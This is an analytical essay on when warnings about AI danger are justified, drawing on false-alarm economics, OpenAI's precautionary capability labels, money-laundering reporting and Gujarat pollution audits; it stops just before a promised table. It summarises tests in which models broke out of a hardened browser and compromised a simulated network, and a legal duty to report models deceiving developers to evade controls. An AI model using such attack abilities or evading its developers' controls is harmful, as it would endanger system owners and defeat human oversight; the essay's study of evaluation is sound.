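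A catastrophe can be very unlikely and still justify a precaution. If delaying a product costs $10 million and would prevent a harm costing $100 billion, the delay is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above one in 10,000. But nobody can reliably tell a one-in-10,000 danger from a one-in-100,000 danger, and dozens of imaginable dangers might pass this test. A company can't take every precaution that passes, so it also has to rank them by how much expected loss each prevents per dollar.

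### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, defends people who warn about unlikely dangers. If losing a flock to wolves is a hundred times as bad as turning out for nothing, she argues, then stopping one attack justifies up to 99 false alarms. At that limit, 99% of alarms are false, and the burden of turning out a hundred times, including once for the real attack, equals the loss of the flock.

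Grace mainly objects to the social custom of accusing people of "crying wolf" when they worried openly about something that turned out fine, even though the boy in the fable lied. She thinks this frightens people who see real risks into waiting until the danger is undeniable.

She assumes that the response prevents the whole loss. If it saves only half the flock, the limit falls from 99 false alarms to 49. She also assumes that the people who respond are the ones who would bear the loss, and that false alarms don't weaken later responses.

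Each warning also has to be worth giving on its own. Suppose 20 warnings concern dangers that each have a 5% chance of occurring, and another 80 concern no danger at all. On average, one of the hundred comes true, which Grace's limit allows, but the responses to the other 80 are wasted. An assessor can't use the limit to excuse warnings that a little more work would have shown to be baseless.

### When writer and reader have different thresholds

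Suppose a shepherd loses a hundredth as much by answering an alarm as he would in a wolf attack. His neighbours own fewer of the sheep, so they lose a tenth as much by answering as they would in an attack. His threshold for acting is therefore a 1% chance of an attack, while theirs is 10%. If he sees a 5% chance, he is right to call for help, but they are right to stay at home, even if they trust him completely and have heard no other alarm all year.

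AI companies are in a similar position to the neighbours. A company that delays a release bears most of the cost, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. An assessor who uses the public's threshold will therefore send the company some warnings that it has no selfish reason to act on, even if it believes them.

The shepherd can do better by giving a probability, such as "5%", than by only shouting. If he shouts at every danger above 1%, his neighbours will learn that most of his calls are about dangers too unlikely for them to act on, and they may stay at home when the chance is 50%.

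He can also ask the neighbours to send just one person to look. Suppose they would lose 10 units by all turning out, 100 in an attack, and 1 by sending one person. If the chance of an attack is 5%, they lose 5 units on average by doing nothing and 10 by turning out. By looking first they lose only 1.5 on average, because they lose 1 on the look and have a 5% chance of losing another 10. Looking first is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1.1%. A warning that is too weak to justify delaying a model may therefore still justify testing it further. The calculation assumes that the person who looks will find the wolf if it is there, but current AI tests aren't guaranteed to find a danger that exists.

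### When false alarms use up credibility

Grace's limit is too generous if each false alarm weakens the response to the next warning. Suppose each one cuts the response by 2%. After 50 false alarms, only about 36% of the original response remains (0.98^50). If the true warning comes last, the break-even point falls from 99 false alarms to 54, even allowing for the money saved when fewer people respond. The 2% is only illustrative. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' insurance experiment, people with an overcautious forecaster offered only about 8% less for protection in the tenth season than people with an accurate one.

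Even so, silence gets no response at all, so it helps only if it saves credibility for a later warning about a more likely danger. Suppose the assessor expects to warn later of a 50% danger, again with a loss of 100 and a response costing 1. That later warning is worth 49 units on average, and a false alarm now would reduce its value by 2%, or about one unit. The assessor should then warn today only if the danger is above about 2%, compared with 1% if false alarms didn't reduce credibility. Even the higher threshold is far below the level at which a danger becomes undeniable.

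### Warnings that cannot fail

An assessor who worries about credibility can easily protect it by leaving the date and the probability out of a warning. Nobody can ever show that "AI may one day cause a catastrophe" was wrong. Readers should discount a warning this vague, but they may not.

Grace proposes recording people's predictions in detail and scoring them. One common method is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three assessors each consider 100 dangers, five of which turn out to be real.

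| Stated chance for every danger | False alarms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 0.0475 |
| 0%, so no warnings | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 50% | 95 | 0.2500 |

Counting false alarms makes the first and third assessors look equally bad and the silent one look perfect. The Brier score ranks the first assessor best and penalizes the third heavily for exaggerating. But the first assessor beats the silent one by only 0.0025, so the silent one could easily score better over a short record.

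No such record will exist for the most serious dangers. Anyone scoring forecasters would have to use nearer-term events, such as whether a model reaches a certain ability by a certain date, and hope that people who forecast those well also judge the risk of catastrophe well.

### Whether AI warnings have already failed

At the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were discounting the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended.

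An essayist who sympathises with the advocates asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. This was a weak test, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them already agreed with the essayist. Still, the critics whose accusations of failed predictions prompted the request hadn't cited any such forecasts either.

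Many of the warnings that critics call failed predictions were calls for regulation. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but did not predict that existing ones would cause a disaster by a given date. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

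Some criticisms are better founded. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The class started at 10^23 training operations, so it included Llama 2, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. The proposal's severity calibration was poor because Llama 2 gave little sign of posing such a risk, although the proposal didn't forecast that the model would cause a catastrophe.

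Readers of the essay disagreed about how advocates should speak. One complained that a popular social media account had described a laboratory experiment as if researchers had caught a model trying to escape in ordinary use. Another thought the summary was fair because every short summary leaves something out. A third argued that careful hedging would never produce urgent political action, and was willing to risk looking foolish.

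The lack of failed forecasts is only mildly reassuring, since it may reflect advocates' reluctance to give dates rather than good judgement. The essayist did offer a test: if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within about ten years, it will be fair to say that the advocates cried wolf.

### The GPT-2 release

Critics' most common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam or abuse. It released a much smaller version and called this decision an experiment, saying it was not sure the decision was right. In many headlines, this became a model "too dangerous to release".

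OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. It published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned misinformation and spam, so it is a poor example of a failed prediction of catastrophe. It does look like a false alarm about those harms from that particular model. Safeguards can't explain the lack of serious harm after November, because by then anyone could download the full model. But the precaution delayed only one model, by nine months, so even a small chance of serious misuse might have justified it. OpenAI gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether the warning was well calibrated.

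The company was right about the kind of harm, but early. By 2026, Mozilla's developers were receiving plausible but worthless security reports written by AI.

### Labels given as a precaution

OpenAI later made this sort of caution routine. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each requires. The relevant levels here are High and the more serious Critical. In precautionary classification, a company has not shown that a model has reached a level but treats it as if it had, because it cannot rule that out.

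In July 2025, OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology, its category for models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", as Fortune (2025) reported. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review.

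Filters are a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack, so a modest probability of that harm is enough to meet the action threshold for adding them, though it might not be enough to justify cancelling the product. *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

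OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same biology label for the same reason, in almost the same words, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Because these models shared a label, readers couldn't use it to tell which was most dangerous, although it still showed which safeguards applied.

The cybersecurity labels varied more. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, was very capable but below High, and predicted that models would reach High "in the near future". According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, GPT-5.2-Codex was also below High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

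Public accounts soon left out these qualifications. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), similarly presented the precaution over ChatGPT agent as a plain statement of danger, though the article itself said "might". If the label was never confirmed, a reader who had seen only these versions would have good reason to call it a false alarm.

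### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra went through the same process in 25 days, and this time OpenAI reached a conclusion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on recent tests and expert assessments. The company tightened its security and paused some work on the model. By 18 August it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, the company said it believed Astra did meet that level.

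OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough for Critical:

- Without human help, the model can find and exploit flaws of all severity levels that a system's makers do not know about, in many well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

The company reported that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, engineers built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system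 from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. OpenAI explained the Critical rating in terms close to the first condition. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The expert-led tests it described only partly support that claim, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

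Outside tests help fill the gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security risks, gives these success rates for finding unknown flaws in real systems.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's success rate at least doubled at every level except the hardest, where neither model solved anything. The results support the claim of a large jump in ability, but the failures at the hardest level matter for a condition that covers flaws of all severity levels.

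The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test closer to the second condition. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models were told only to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), and they devised new techniques to do it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

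A well-defended target, a broad goal and a new method come close to the wording of the second condition. But the network was small, no human defenders were watching it, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. A senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that they did not show a model could evade a capable security team.

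AISI had itself been too optimistic about how long the network would hold. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Because the prediction had a clear event and a deadline, everyone can see that it failed. (The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median was about 15.)

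### Whether an unproven label is a false alarm

Scoring a precautionary label by what the model can do, rather than by whether an attack follows, makes it less likely that the label will count as a false alarm because its safeguards worked. Evaluators can test what a model can do by switching off its safeguards, as AISI did with both Astra models. By this standard, OpenAI's August concern about Astra looks well founded. It is still unclear whether the label for ChatGPT agent was justified, because the laboratory trial of models from the same period neither showed nor ruled out substantial help to novices.

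It is also unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger successor, at High, which doesn't prove that the earlier model had reached that level but suggests that its label was at most some months early. When capabilities are rising quickly, a premature label usually means a few months of safeguards that the model did not yet need. If progress stalled just below a level, the unneeded safeguards would continue, and the company would need a way to remove the label.

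"Cannot rule out" is also vague. It could describe a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and no single outcome can refute it. Scorers could still check how often models with and without the label turn out to have the capability, but there are too few cases so far to say much. OpenAI has at least withheld labels from some models rather than flagging all of them.

The later cases of 2026 read more like findings. In November, OpenAI raised its rating of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, from High to Critical. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

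In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new system card, in which OpenAI "determined" that both models meet Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI made the same determination about GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, for High in AI self-improvement. It had first applied the High biology rating 16 months earlier, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. The firmer wording now doesn't show that ChatGPT agent had already reached High in 2025.

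Mowshowitz doubts that the new models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he is "not so confident that they don't". A company that shared his doubts, and applied the Critical rating whenever it couldn't rule out that level of danger, would have to apply it to these models. OpenAI rated them High. So a company that uses precautionary labels must still decide how small a chance of danger counts as ruled out, and readers can't judge that decision unless the company publishes the threshold.

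## What leads assessors to warn too much or too little

When an assessor cannot rule out a danger, the decision to warn depends partly on what would happen to the assessor after a missed danger or a false alarm. An assessor who expects to be punished only for missed dangers will tend to overreport, meaning to warn on weak suspicion. Assessors tend to warn too little if they would lose a client by warning and lose nothing by keeping quiet. Economists have studied overreporting in banks and underreporting among pollution auditors.

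### Why a bank might report everything

Banks must tell the authorities about transfers that look like money laundering. American law deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague so that criminals cannot work around a fixed rule. The economist Előd Takáts modelled how a bank decides what to report in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006).

In his model, an honest bank examines a transfer and gets a high or low signal. Laundering usually produces a high signal, but legal transfers sometimes do too. The bank then either files a report or stays silent. The report is too short to convey how strong the suspicion was, so the government learns only that the bank filed one. The government fines the bank if it later proves laundering in a transfer the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer. Nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew, so the fine can't depend on whether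 its silence was reasonable.

Suppose one transfer in ten is laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and 80 of those give a high signal. Of the 900 legal transfers, 180 also give a high signal. A high signal therefore means about a 31% chance of laundering (80 out of 260), and a low signal means about a 3% chance (20 out of 740).

Suppose also that a report costs the bank 1 unit, and that half of all unreported laundering eventually comes to light. If a transfer has probability *p* of being laundering and the fine is *F*, not reporting it costs the bank 0.5*pF* on average. The bank reports the transfer when that average exceeds 1. It therefore reports transfers with a high signal once the fine exceeds 6.5, and also those with a low signal once the fine exceeds 74.

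| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Chance of laundering after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6.5 | Nothing | 0 | – |
| 6.5 to 74 | High signals only | 260 | 31% |
| Above 74 | Everything | 1,000 | 10% |

Above 74, a report doesn't change the government's initial estimate of 10%, like a warning from an assessor who flags every system. With enough staff to investigate 260 transfers, the government would catch 80 launderers if the bank reported selectively. If the bank reported everything, the government would catch about 26, the same as if it picked transfers at random.

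As fines rise, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to their original level, a pattern Takáts calls an "Information Laffer curve". Very high fines are worse than no fines, because the bank spends money examining and reporting transfers but the government learns nothing from the reports.

The example has so far assumed that examining a transfer is free. If it costs the bank *m*, the fine must also be high enough to make examining worthwhile, which raises the lower limit on the fine to 6.5 + 25*m*. The upper limit stays at 74. Once an examination costs more than 2.7 times as much as a report, the lower limit exceeds the upper one, and no fine will make the bank report selectively.

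### Lower fines and a charge for reporting

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines. Regulators could also promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period, which he calls a safe harbour.

His second remedy is a fee for each report. Each additional report makes the others less informative, but a bank has no reason to care about this unless it has to pay. Suppose an examination costs 4 units. The bank will examine transfers only if the fine is at least 106.5, but any fine above 74 makes it report everything, so no fine works. If the government adds a fee of 1 to the existing cost of a report, fines between 113 and 148 work. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, so that the industry lost nothing but each bank still had a reason to limit its reports.

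Less intuitively, Takáts's model implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government that fears a crime more will investigate it harder, so it is more likely to catch a bank that fails to report it. In the example, if 80% of unreported laundering came to light instead of 50%, the highest fine at which banks still report selectively would drop from 74 to about 46. A fine of 60 would then lead them to report everything. Takáts thinks the United States made this mistake when it raised fines under the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001.

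### Evidence from three countries

Takáts's evidence comes from American trends. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. The American agency that collects the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious. These trends fit the model, but Takáts has no comparison group, and prosecutors could have had other reasons for bringing fewer cases after 2001.

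Italy has better data, but researchers there have reached conflicting conclusions. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. The researchers compared changes in reporting at inspected banks and similar uninspected ones, and found that an inspection raised the number of reports by about 18%. The share of reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated high-risk did not fall. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that led to formal action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

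This is good evidence that pressure on banks doesn't necessarily dilute their reports. It doesn't refute Takáts, because in his model pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit, and fines in Italy may have been below it. The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, so they were assessing their own employers' inspections.

Banks rate the risk of their own reports, and they already rated more of them high-risk than the intelligence unit did. Gara and colleagues also found that after an inspection, the share that banks rated high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, while the unit's ratings showed no clear increase. They suggest that the banks either sincerely thought they were finding riskier transfers or wanted to look diligent. In either case, pressure to report seems to have raised the banks' own risk ratings more than those of an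 outside expert.

*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers an earlier period, 2009 to 2012. Italy had just told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk and less on fixed criteria. The researchers concluded that banks began to report on weaker evidence. Dismissed reports rose from 7.5% of those the intelligence unit analysed in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 4.0% in 2011. The researchers attribute the fall to a new computer system at the unit.

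That may be true, but a figure that changes with the unit's software is a poor measure of what banks are doing. The researchers' estimate of how much evidence banks required is also a poor measure, because they calculated it from the ratio of reports to crimes, and it would drop whenever reports increased, whatever the reason. They also infer from their model that banks missed fewer launderers, though they had no data on missed cases. If banks did miss fewer, the extra false alarms may have been worth it.

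The Netherlands at first seemed to have avoided the problem. Its move to risk-based reporting brought fewer reports and better information, according to Unger in *How to Dodge Drowning in Data?* (2009), whereas most countries that made the same move got more reports and worse information because banks feared being punished for not reporting. This contrast broadly fits Takáts's argument, since Gara and colleagues note that Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks while American ones preferred harsh sanctions.

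The Dutch lost this advantage when banks and other institutions had to start flagging any transaction that involved a country on an EU blacklist. Couvée reports in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that this produced about 358,000 filings in one year, more than the country's analysts could handle, and that fewer than 1% contained possible evidence of crime. DNB, the Dutch central bank, has also noted a sharp rise in banks' reports and called for a more risk-based approach. The blacklist filings resulted from the rule itself rather than from fines, since it required institutions to report these transactions regardless of how suspicious they were.

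### Auditors who work for the firms they audit

Assessors have the opposite bias, toward warning too little, when they need the goodwill of the firm they are assessing. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private environmental auditors. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

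Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Independent teams went back to some plants and measured the pollution again.
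- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements.

Under the old system, implausibly many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, about 56% of the plants they passed were breaking the limit. That is close to the 59% for all plants, so the regulator learned almost nothing from a pass.

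Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that their errors under the old rules came from the incentives rather than a lack of skill.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which an honest audit would now reveal. The experiment is unusually strong evidence that better incentives for assessors can reduce the harm itself, but it tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

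### Who pays for a warning about AI

An AI developer that assesses its own model shares some incentives with both Takáts's bank and the polluting plant. Like the bank, it holds information that the authorities lack and may be penalized for not reporting it, but it also has a product to protect, as the plant does. This weakens the case for lower fines. Takáts recommends them because a bank is an honest informant with little interest in the crime, so high fines only distort what it reports. For a developer, lower fines would reduce defensive warnings but would also reduce the penalty for concealing information.

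A developer could warn too much about some dangers and too little about others, because its bias probably depends on the consequences of each warning. OpenAI's precautionary label for ChatGPT agent required extra filters, which cost far less than cancelling the launch. A company has little reason to resist such a label, especially if it fears blame for a missed danger. A finding that would stop a launch costs much more, so the company is more likely to understate the danger.

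Outside evaluators are closer to the Gujarat auditors, since developers often chose and paid the assessors in early AI audits. An evaluator who charges nothing may still need the developer to grant access to an unreleased model, and can lose that access after a harsh report.

METR has publicly criticised the evidence behind Anthropic's ratings, so an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still criticise it. But outsiders see only published reviews, and can't tell how many evaluators softened a finding or were never invited to review. Nobody has compared AI evaluators under different systems of payment and access, so the size of any bias is unknown.

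Some assessors have reasons to exaggerate instead. Mayne suspects that frightening demonstrations may bring money and staff to the researchers who run them. A campaign group that says a danger has receded may find it harder to raise funds. Funding assessments with donations instead of developers' money would therefore not guarantee that they are neutral.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) borrows an idea that worked in Gujarat, choosing at random what to check. A laboratory would have to submit a fixed share of its more important safety claims, picked by lottery, to a third party that would try to reproduce or refute them. The lottery would prevent the laboratory from steering the checkers towards the results most likely to hold up. Researchers would also have to disclose when they had access that others lacked, so that readers could give less weight to findings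 that outsiders can't repeat. The paper concedes that a rich company might still produce convincing but empty paperwork.

Checks of this kind would work best on measurements. An outsider with access to a model can repeat a test of how often it finds software flaws, just as the teams in Gujarat remeasured the pollution, but there is no similar way to check a judgement that the overall risk of catastrophe is "very low". Developers' incentives could still influence these judgements even if every test result they were based on were accurate.

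### What the law charges for silence

Several governments now penalise AI developers for leaving things out. The maximum penalties in the laws as enacted differ enormously.

| Law | Maximum fine | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | $1 million per violation | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
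| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models, without undue delay |

Takáts's reasoning gives a rough idea of how such fines might affect reporting. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would face a maximum EU fine of $600 million. Suppose it has found signs of a reportable problem and, as in the bank example, half of all concealed problems come to light. It gains by reporting if the report costs less than the expected fine.

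| | Expected fine if the company is 31% sure | Expected fine if it is 3% sure |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million maximum | about $154,000 | about $14,000 |
| $600 million maximum | about $92 million | about $8 million |

The EU fine would justify filing a report even on the weaker signal if the report required only a few days of staff time. But if a report might delay a major launch, the fines in California and New York would be far too small to persuade a company to file, and even the EU's might not be enough. High fines could therefore lead companies to file many routine reports without producing the few they most want to withhold.

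These figures overstate the legal pressure because regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty, but they also leave out the lawsuits and loss of reputation that a company risks by hiding a danger. The laws depend less on suspicion than the banking rules do, since a regulator can easily check whether a company published a required document. Some duties still call for judgement. In California, for example, a company must report a model that deceives it to evade the company's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

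California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. On its face, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a company could be penalized for a false alarm, unlike the bank in Takáts's model. But the exception makes a penalty unlikely when a sincere warning turns out to be wrong.

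Unlike the bank's short form, AI risk reports have room for probabilities and reasons. If Takáts's bank could write "3%" or "31%" on each report, and the government could rely on the figure, reporting everything would create unnecessary paperwork but would not hide the serious cases. Overreporting hides them again when a company reduces its findings to a single label or has a reason to inflate the figure. The Italian banks' rising risk ratings show that more detailed reports don't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

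Investor documents may already suffer from overreporting. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus, but they don't sue it for listing too many. Takáts suspected a similar problem in company accounts, and cited a finding that the average annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. So the mention of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus is weaker evidence of what the company believes than the same words in a document the law did not require.

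### Whether companies sell fear

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate danger deliberately. In the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, the linguist Emily Bender described the companies' warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". She argued that the warnings distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

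Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that a frightening system card may be the best advertising, since a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. It gives the example of the story about GPT-4 and the hired worker. The article points out that OpenAI's system card left out the prompts and human interventions, so in this case at least, the exaggeration began with the company.

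Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls AI companies' behaviour "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that they could build useful products without presenting themselves as reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology. He wants them to explain the benefits, justify the costs and say that they do not intend to cause existential harm. This would make their public statements less alarming, but also less informative if some of the danger is real.

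Other critics see a political motive, but they disagree about what the companies want. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks instead of sowing doubt. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a similar argument that talk of danger helps companies avoid regulation. By contrast, Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks executives want to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that the companies will write themselves and that will burden smaller and foreign competitors.

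These theories are hard to test together, because a company that resists regulation fits one and a company that asks for it fits the other. Bode's version does at least predict that the rules a company supports will cost it less than they cost its rivals. Someone could check this for each law, but a general warning about AI isn't evidence either way.

The technology publication Big Technology replies that warnings of extinction would be disastrous marketing. American politicians have responded to Anthropic researchers' warnings by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres. Such measures could reduce AI companies' revenue and make it harder to sell shares, just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. Big Technology also says that many people in the industry sincerely fear the technology, although it regards their probability estimates as guesses.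 It adds that individual whistleblowers can gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs by speaking out.

The reply is convincing about employees who say that AI might kill everyone, but less so about milder company statements. A company might want customers to hear that its model is too good at hacking for general release, without wanting lawmakers to hear that it could end civilisation. A warning may also have been meant as promotion even if it backfired.

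The content of the reports is better evidence than speculation about motives. If companies were mainly using fear to promote their models, they should exaggerate what the models can do and say little about their own failures. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 and the worker fits this pattern. But Anthropic published both results of its browser test, even though the lower one made the model look less impressive, and disclosing the gap in its classifier was unlikely to attract customers. Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra also largely supported OpenAI's claim of a large jump in ability.

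The marketing theory therefore explains some claims but is a poor general explanation of company risk reports. A warning with a proven commercial motive could still be true, but readers would have reason to look harder for missing context, especially when the warning makes the product look impressive and outsiders can't repeat the test.

### Warnings between rivals

A company gains if its competitors slow down, so they have more reason than the public to distrust its warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, analyses this problem for two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

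The model has two main results. First, each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Second, a laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse damages trust in the evidence the two laboratories share. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it independently.

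A simple example, separate from the model, shows how much selective publication can weaken evidence. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new training method is dangerous, and a test of the method is right 80% of the time, as in the bank example. If a laboratory agrees in advance to run one test and publish the result, an alarming result should raise the rival's estimate to 31%. But suppose the rival suspects that the laboratory ran ten independent tests and published only the most alarming result. Even if the method is harmless, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will be alarming, so the same published result should raise the rival's estimate only to about 11%.

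An honest laboratory that ran just one test has the same difficulty, because its rival cannot tell that it ran only one, and a promise of honesty doesn't help much. But if the rival could run the test itself, or pick one at random from the laboratory's complete records, an alarming result would again justify an estimate of 31%. Laboratories may be reluctant to allow this, since the records could reveal how their models work.

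Verifying a warning can lead people to believe it, but does not ensure that they act on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and examines the effect of a "warning shot", a disaster that is serious but leaves humanity intact. The developers would come to think AI more dangerous, but each would still lose almost everything if the other won, so the pressure to deploy first would hardly change. If each rated its own chances above its rival's, the disaster would even speed up the race. In this model, a warning shot slows the developers only if it is severe enough to change what they stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for the harm they cause.

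Both results come from mathematical models of very simple races, not from data on how real companies behave. They do imply that if a company doesn't act on a rival's warning, that is only weak evidence that it has grown tired of warnings. It may never have believed this one, or may have believed it but decided it would lose too much by stopping alone.

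## What AI companies did after reports, tests and incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their most important work in 2026, even though a company that stops work alone may lose ground to its rivals. The events before each interruption give the most direct evidence of what makes an AI company act. The table relies mainly on the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's posts explaining the delays to GPT-6 Astra.

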